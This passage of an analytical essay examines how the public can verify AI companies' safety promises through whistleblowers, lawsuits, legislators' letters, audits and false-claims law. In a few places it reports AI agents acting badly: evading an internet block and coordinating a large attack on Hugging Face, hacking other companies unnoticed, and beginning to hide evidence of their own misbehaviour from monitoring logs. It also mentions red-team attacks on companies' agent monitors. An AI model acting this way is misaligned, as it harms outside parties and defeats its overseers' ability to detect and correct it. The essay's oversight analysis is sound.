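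Press reports can also become more dramatic as other outlets repeat them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* began by repeating a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team. The article went on to explain that the work continued under senior staff in other teams, but a reader who saw only the first sentence would probably have thought the work had stopped. The Next Web later added a note admitting that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and nobody disputes that OpenAI reassigned the work.

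### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had an unusually strong reason not to speak. In a passage that Willison reprinted, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company asked them to sign an agreement not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

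Technology companies often use shares to make up for lower salaries, so OpenAI was threatening to take back part of the pay its staff had already earned. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

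The day after Leike resigned, Altman said on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Four days later Vox published leaked company documents. One of them, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, set up the company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Piper, several passages in it gave OpenAI near-arbitrary power over staff members' shares.

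Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the terms. He had signed them 13 months before he said he was unaware of them, so his claim deserves some scepticism. His signature does not prove that he had read and remembered them, though, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers prepare.

OpenAI never enforced the threat, but a former employee deciding in 2023 whether to talk to a reporter could not know that it wouldn't. They also could not safely ask others who had signed, because the agreement barred signers from admitting that it existed.

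Altman said the company was already changing its exit papers, and any former employee worried about an old agreement could ask him to fix it. Outsiders could not easily check this either. In August, Grassley was still asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and he wanted copies of the new agreements.

### Formal complaints and legal protection

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about a complaint they had filed. They alleged that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. US securities rules forbid companies from using such agreements to stop people reporting suspected violations to the SEC. The complaint came a month after a group of OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks.

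Filing a formal complaint can be less risky than resigning publicly, because a regulator can keep the complainant's name confidential and the law forbids retaliation. The regulator can also demand documents that a reporter would never see. But the public may learn nothing for years, and it learned of the OpenAI complaint only because others obtained the letter about it. A complaint also has to fall within the regulator's powers. The SEC protects investors, so this complaint concerned whether OpenAI's agreements were legal, not anything the whistleblowers wanted to disclose about safety.

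California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. It also bars developers from using contracts, including confidentiality agreements, to prevent such reports. Developers with revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and brief their directors on the reports at least every quarter.

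SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased model weights. An employee who sees the company ignore its own published rules on weight security can therefore report a violation of the law.

The protection has several gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in the data centre who noticed a disguised training run would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor.
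- The danger must be specific and substantial, and catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety team that is short of chips does not meet that test.
- A promise in a blog post or an interview is not part of the framework. If OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge the same way today, an employee who reported a shortfall could not rely on SB 53 unless the company had also written the pledge into its framework.
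- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect talking to a journalist, an outside testing organisation or the public.

California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law. A company can break many of its safety promises without breaking any law.

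The last gap may have mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the researchers as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper on why companies should keep models' reasoning readable.

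All three had been posting about the dangers of AI. On 11 September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so. In a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*), OpenAI accused the three of "breaking the trust essential to our work". It did not cite their posts as a reason for parting ways with them.

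OpenAI may be right. A company can't let staff decide for themselves which secrets to share, and an outside evaluator can work only if the company trusts it with information. But if a researcher warned an evaluator that the company was misleading it, the company could call that mishandling sensitive information too. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the three disclosed. Either way, the dismissals will probably make other staff more careful.

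### Lawsuits

The person who sues bears most of the cost of a lawsuit. The suit can force others to disclose information, because witnesses must answer under oath and each side can demand the other's private records. Outsiders may then get more reliable evidence than an anonymous estimate. For example, Greg Brockman gave his estimate of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending in testimony.

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was the largest test of this so far. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial ran in a federal court in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the witnesses included Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the chair of OpenAI's board. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original commitment to safety. Altman testified that OpenAI had to become a for-profit company to raise enough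 money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

Much of the evidence was about character. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner, a former board member, to argue that Altman could not be trusted. They also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held a stake. Altman said that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death.

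This is relevant to anyone relying on Altman's word, but it does not establish whether OpenAI kept a particular safety promise. The case concerned OpenAI's mission and structure, so neither side had much reason to prove how many chips the Superalignment team received or how well the company guarded its weights. Lawyers also choose evidence that helps their client. Musk's own AI company, which had very few safety staff, competes with OpenAI, so he had an interest in damaging OpenAI whether or not it had neglected safety.

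The prospect of a lawsuit can preserve evidence long before a trial. On 4 August 2026, state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records about the attack on Hugging Face, including any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). A court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. If employees objected to the tests in writing, a judge or jury may eventually read their objections.

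### Questions from legislators

A legislator can send a company written questions with very little effort. Employees who know the answers don't have to take any risk, because the company's lawyers and executives write the reply. An individual member of the US Congress cannot force the company to answer, so the reply usually contains what the company has decided it can safely disclose.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas led 28 members of Congress in a letter to OpenAI on 10 August 2026, asking for the logs of the Hugging Face attack, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient two days later. By his account, OpenAI mostly referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by other organisations. It did not release the logs. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but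 declined to describe them or say how many there were.

The outside reports gave more information than the reply. They showed that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents first got past the company's block on internet access on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times.

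Casar listed nine sets of questions that OpenAI had not answered. One set concerned OpenAI's promises in its Preparedness Framework. He asked what danger level OpenAI had assigned to the models under the framework, who had decided this and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began. The answers would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had broken the framework or the framework had required too little. He also asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. No OpenAI document had confirmed or denied those reports. He gave the company until 15 September to answer.

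Casar and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic on the same day in August, after the company disclosed that its models had hacked other companies in three incidents without its knowledge. Anthropic also replied with some information, but Casar's office judged that neither company had met the request (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar later sponsored a bill to ban superintelligent AI, so his standard for a sufficient answer is probably high. Still, anyone can confirm that a question about dates and danger levels has received no answer.

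Republican Senator Josh Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, with a deadline of 1 October, and said the company was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legislators often base their questions on press reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office attributed his letter to new reporting in the New York Times, and Senator Grassley's 2024 letter relied heavily on the Washington Post. A letter that repeats a newspaper's claims adds pressure on the company but provides no new evidence that the claims are true.

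### Companies' own admissions

A company that reports its own failure faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but no employee has to risk a career. The company can also give details that nobody else has. For example, only Anthropic could have established how often its scoring program had received its models' reasoning.

The company also decides how much to disclose and when. Casar complained that the Hugging Face attack was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. OpenAI may not have known the full scale in July, but readers who relied on those disclosures would have underestimated what happened. News of the hack was already public when OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face would presumably have kept looking for the attacker, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than a company whose broken promise had no outside victim.

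A company can admit only the failures it has noticed. Anthropic did not know about the three attacks by its models when they took place, and OpenAI found its accidental training on reasoning only after building a system to look for it. A company that searches carefully will have more failures to report than one that doesn't.

### What silence tells us

For most uncheckable promises, nobody has reported a breach. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a breach would have been to surface.

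Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a company is breaking a promise, and a broken promise has a 30 percent chance of becoming public within a year. In 100 such cases, 50 companies would be breaking the promise and 15 of them would be exposed. Of the 85 companies not exposed, 35, or about 41 percent, would be breaking it. If the chance of exposure were only 5 percent, that share would be about 49 percent.

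| Chance that a breach surfaces within a year | Probability of a breach after one quiet year | After three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 26% |
| 5% | 49% | 46% |

The calculation assumes that the breach lasts the whole time and that nobody falsely accuses a company that is keeping its promise. The three-year figures also assume that the chance of exposure is the same each year, however long the secret has lasted. But a secret may survive its first year because few people know it, so a second and third year without exposure are less reassuring than the table suggests.

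False accusations make an accusation weaker evidence of a broken promise, and they also make a year without one weaker evidence that the promise was kept. If a company that breaks its promise has a 30 percent chance of being accused each year, and a company that keeps it has a 10 percent chance, a year without an accusation lowers the probability of a breach from 50 percent to only 44 percent. An accusation raises it to 75 percent.

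The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know. If each person who knew had a 2 percent chance of speaking out each year, and each decided independently, the chance of exposure within a year would be 30 percent with 18 people and 6 percent with three. This helps explain why the compute shortage became public fairly quickly, since all of the roughly 25 people on the team could see it. Only three people might know about a weakness in the system that protects the weights.

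But employees don't decide independently whether to speak. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion, and the public heard of it about 15 months later. If 200 employees had each had a separate 2 percent chance of speaking within a year, the news would almost certainly have come out in that time. They probably all had the same reasons for keeping quiet. They could lose their shares under the exit agreements, and the company had told them that the intruder was no great danger. The compute shortage reached the press only after the team's leaders had left and the team had been disbanded, which changed everyone's reasons for keeping quiet at the same time.

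Differences in how freely staff can speak also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose 40 percent of companies with outspoken staff are breaking a promise, and 80 percent of companies with silent staff. If a breach has a 30 percent chance of becoming public at the first kind of company and a 5 percent chance at the second, the public will hear of breaches at 12 percent of the first kind and 4 percent of the second. Companies with outspoken staff will then seem three times as likely to break the promise, even though they are half as likely to.

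Openness about failures may affect the reputations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Hubinger was able to say publicly that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and both companies have published embarrassing faults in their own training. Companies that are rarely in the news for such things may be more careful, or their staff may be more afraid to speak. Critics who treat every candid remark as a scandal give companies a reason to discourage candour.

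Outsiders can adjust for this a little by looking at what happens to people who speak out, what they have to sign when they leave, and whether either has changed. If OpenAI's researchers post less about safety in the year after the October dismissals, a lack of new allegations that year will be weaker evidence that the company is keeping its promises than it would have been before the dismissals.

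## Inspection by outside auditors

In an audit, a few outsiders examine company conduct that the public still cannot see, and they publish their conclusions. People who could not rely on the company's word can then rely on the auditors', provided that the auditors saw enough, understood what they saw and were free to report it.

Suppose a company promises that nobody can open its model weights without a colleague's approval. An auditor reads the access logs, tries to open the weights with one employee's password, and asks engineers what they do in an emergency. The auditor might then publish only one sentence, saying that the rule held in every case it checked. It could publish the same sentence even if employees had broken the rule, because the company handed over logs from only one of its data centres, because the auditor did not think to ask about emergency accounts, or because the auditor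 wanted the company to hire it again.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was an adviser at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well but also have an interest in seeing more of it.

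They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can still mislead people about the rest. A company may protect its public chatbot with strict login checks but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. An auditor who looked only at the chatbot would report good security, but a thief could still copy the model. Similarly, an auditor might approve a company's best-known model while staff use a riskier one internally.

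The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, plus written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
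| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, compute records, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
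| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, physical tests of chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, it said, but only if significant investment began soon.

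They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. A frontier company can easily afford this. An audit costing $5 million a year would equal 0.01 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The lack of trained auditors and working technology is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

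### Which level each promise needs

Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which level suits which purpose, but their descriptions suggest answers for the promises that outsiders cannot check.

An AAL-2 audit should be enough to establish whether a company has the security measures it claims, such as an insider-threat programme or a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. A promise that covers every copy of the weights needs AAL-3, because an AAL-2 auditor checks only samples and could miss a forgotten copy. No level can establish that nobody has stolen the weights. The levels measure how well an audit resists deception by the company, but a skilled spy would deceive the company too, so it may not know about the theft. Even an AAL-3 audit can miss tampering with chips before they reach the company, which is one way a foreign state might gain access.

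If a company promises safety a minimum share of its compute, an AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the jobs it counts as safety really ran and used the chips claimed, but the company's total compute is harder to confirm. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, because accounting for all of it is technically difficult. If a company reports using 20 out of 100 units for safety but has another 25 units in a data centre that the auditor does not know about, the true share is 16 percent. An auditor would need AAL-3 to rule out a gap that large. Checking a cap on capabilities work would also require at least AAL-3, because the auditor has to look for forbidden work everywhere.

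Promises of research restraint are the hardest to audit. An AAL-2 auditor who samples training logs might find a forbidden method but could not show that the company had never used it. The paper's example of an AAL-3 finding is that no undisclosed training run exceeded "the agreed threshold". A secret experiment on 1 percent of a company's compute could easily stay below such a threshold, so ruling it out would require AAL-4. An auditor could not detect an experiment registered under a false label from compute accounts alone.

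Auditors can use today's methods to check specific security measures, but they can check most promises about compute and research only if they assume the company is honest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It was not checking whether Anthropic had kept a promise, but checking any promise to limit the pace of AI development would require answering the same question. Outsiders cannot answer it because the pace depends on unreleased models and private data.

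The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work. The METR staff interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered both released and unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. The assessment was closest to AAL-2 in access and duration, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

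METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

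The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst handles the data. Under other reasonable choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included other developers' models it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

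METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. These conclusions do not extend far beyond tasks with clear answers, because a model can improve quickly at those and more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we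 do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it did not tell readers how close to two the estimate was, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed that figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have known this from the public report, so inside access clearly made a difference in this case.

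### What a reader can conclude without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before it was published. According to the report's opening note, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

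Anthropic's reason is plausible. An account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help every competitor, and publishing it could speed up the development that the assessment was meant to help people control. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether it did.

The report is therefore best treated as expert testimony. Because METR could publish its main conclusions, a reader can be fairly sure that Anthropic did not suppress them. But other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning for mistakes. Their review would be especially useful because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledged, had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa also notes that the main finding was the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

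The withheld evidence makes METR's finding weaker but far from worthless, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose METR is right about questions like this four times out of five, so that 20 of every 100 findings are wrong. If METR could publish all its evidence, and critics then caught half the wrong findings and rejected none of the right ones, 90 findings would remain, and 80 of them would be right. A reader could be 89 percent confident in one of those remaining findings, compared with 80 percent in a finding that nobody else could examine.

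Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, had objected to this kind of arrangement about six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that if experts are still working out what the evidence means, they cannot develop standards from the private judgement of a few evaluators.

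This is a good argument about the danger of a model, which is Cotra's main concern. It applies less to many of the promises companies make about their own conduct. A competent auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to settle factual questions such as whether two people must approve access to a file, or whether a scoring program received a model's reasoning. On those questions, the public loses much less by seeing only a short conclusion from someone who saw the records.

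### Plans for more audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would work inside the company, check that it follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

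Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised, but it can require redactions, as EconoTimes emphasised. Under these rules, METR published its conclusion in the November assessment without most of the best evidence for it.

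Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that leading models are safe.

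The White House accord of September 2026 applies to more companies but is vaguer about the auditors' work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "auditors or evaluators", and its existing arrangement with METR may already meet that description.

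The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight, to test advanced models before companies deploy them. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the essay as a pitch for something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf but, unlike the planned body, is supervised by a government regulator.

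| Arrangement | What it covers | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Models, training, safety practices and commitments | Anthropic | METR accepts no payment; Anthropic and Accenture are both investing in their partnership | METR has published its first assessment |
| White House accord | Each company's safety controls | Each company | Presumably each company, as it hires the auditor | Companies have until 31 December to hire |
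| Planned standards body | Tests of models before deployment | The companies are setting it up themselves | Presumably its members | The founders hope to launch it by early 2027 |

Only the first of these clearly covers promises that outsiders cannot check. Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company guards its weights, how much compute it gives to safety or which methods it used in training. The accord's auditors could examine weight security if a company asked them to, but the published deadlines do not require it.

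An auditor who finds a broken promise also cannot make the company keep it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wanted rules that oblige companies to fix what auditors find, and channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, because evaluation could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

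### Auditors who depend on the company

The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. The post also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

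Financial auditors with ties like these would probably have to step aside. But METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway, because it has twice acted in ways that an evaluator seeking only to please Anthropic would not have. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised the small sample in a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November METR published the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

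On the main question, though, METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk from the models under review was low. That may be true, but METR has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to stop a project or delay a launch, which is the only kind that would fully test its independence.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges replies that a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This is a serious weakness, although outsiders would notice if METR left, and many would assume Anthropic was hiding something serious. A company could avoid that suspicion by keeping the evaluators but gradually showing them less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do. The FRONTIER Act,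 a bipartisan US House bill that OpenAI supports, would address the problem more directly by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

Compulsory evaluation would need many more evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, and placing six at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36. METR can now afford to grow. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Other auditors will probably rely on fees from the companies they inspect. To protect them from pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, full disclosure of financial ties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that applies government-approved standards and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

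### Auditors as a security risk

Each person with access to a company's secrets is someone a thief can bribe or hack, and an auditor's list of unrepaired weaknesses would be especially valuable to a thief. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own organization. In March attackers stole a digital key and used it to run up a large bill on publicly available models. In May someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

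An auditor that works for several companies could also carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. Someone who has seen how one company solved a problem may find it hard to give a competitor a neutral opinion on the same subject.

Auditors can reduce both risks by leaving the information where it is. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's computers on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest using methods from company mergers, where a small team reads sensitive documents in an isolated system and takes no part in decisions that the information could influence. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

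To check a promise about weight security, an auditor needs only the means to test whether unauthorised people can reach the weights, not the weights themselves. The added risk is therefore modest, and if six extra people could defeat a company's defences, its security was already inadequate.

### Preparing for a visit

A company that knows when an auditor is coming can suspend a forbidden experiment, coach the staff who will be interviewed, and choose which records to show. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

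A company preparing for an inspection can hide only the faults it knows about, and many of the known failures surprised the company itself. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. According to METR, another of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI in October, with a similar result. Both companies knew that the testers were coming. Short, announced visits are therefore quite useful for finding careless mistakes, though they have almost no chance of exposing fraud.

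Surprise inspections make fraud harder to hide. A company that knows the dates can pause the forbidden work, and the inspector will never find it. If a company breaks a promise for ten weeks of the year, and an inspector who visited during those weeks would notice, four surprise inspections on random days would have a 57 percent chance of catching it at least once. Auditors who work in the building every day should do better, although employees may learn what not to discuss in front of them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend random samples of logs and protected channels through which employees can tell the auditor what to look for.

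### Research that leaves few records

Some promises concern researchers' goals. Two people can agree over lunch to pursue a forbidden goal, and the code they write afterwards may look the same as code for a permitted one. An AAL-3 auditor could read internal messages about safety and interview everyone involved, but people who know an auditor reads their messages can talk in person instead.

Intentions matter less if auditors measure results. METR did not need to know Anthropic's aims to estimate how fast its models were improving. But the estimate also shows how imprecise such measurements can be. Suppose Anthropic had promised to keep its progress below 1.5 times the old rate. METR's main figure of 1.9 would suggest a breach, but the figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would suggest that Anthropic had kept its promise. An arbitrator would have trouble choosing between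 them unless the promise specified how to calculate the rate.

AI agents make inspection easier in one way and harder in another. An agent usually logs its instructions and much of what it does, so a company that hands research to agents has records that human researchers would not have left. But an agent may also interfere with those records. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. An auditor would therefore have to check that agents had not altered their logs, even if the company's managers were hiding nothing.

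## Legal penalties for false statements about safety

An auditor who finds that a company has misdescribed its safety work can only report it, but a court can make the company pay. The law can discourage companies from breaking their promises without requiring any particular safety measure. For example, even if no law requires a company to have two people approve access to its model weights, a company that claims to have this rule and then drops it would have to stop making the claim or risk a penalty under a law against false safety claims. Such a law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask the security team whether a claim is true before anyone publishes it.

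### The main laws

| Law | What it covers | Who can sue or fine | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims made to US consumers | The commission | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order to stop, then fines for disobeying it |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | Claims made in trade or commerce | The state; consumers who lost money | The claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
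| US securities law | Statements to investors | Investors and the SEC | An important statement was false; outside a prospectus, usually also intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, plus fines |
| California's SB 53 | A company's safety framework, and its statements about catastrophic risk | The state attorney general | The company broke its framework or made a materially false or misleading statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
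| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The state attorney general | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Safety duties, and information given to the European Commission | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Consumer protection laws like Florida's exist mainly to police advertising. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law on 1 June 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted the state's attorney general calling it the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so the state does not have to prove a deliberate lie. If a court counted 100,000 misled Floridians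 as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

These laws are poorly suited to promises about compute or weights because they require that a claim matter to consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot may care whether the company tested it, but probably doesn't care what share of the company's chips went to safety research. The people known to have relied on OpenAI's 20 percent pledge were its own researchers, not consumers. Florida mentions the pledge as background, misdating it to 2022, but does not include it in its list of statements it calls deceptive.

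Securities law, which protects people who buy shares, became more important to AI safety claims on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling stock to the public. Buyers in such a sale can sue over an important false statement in the final version of the S-1 without proving that the company lied on purpose. For a false statement in a blog post or an interview, they generally have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss.

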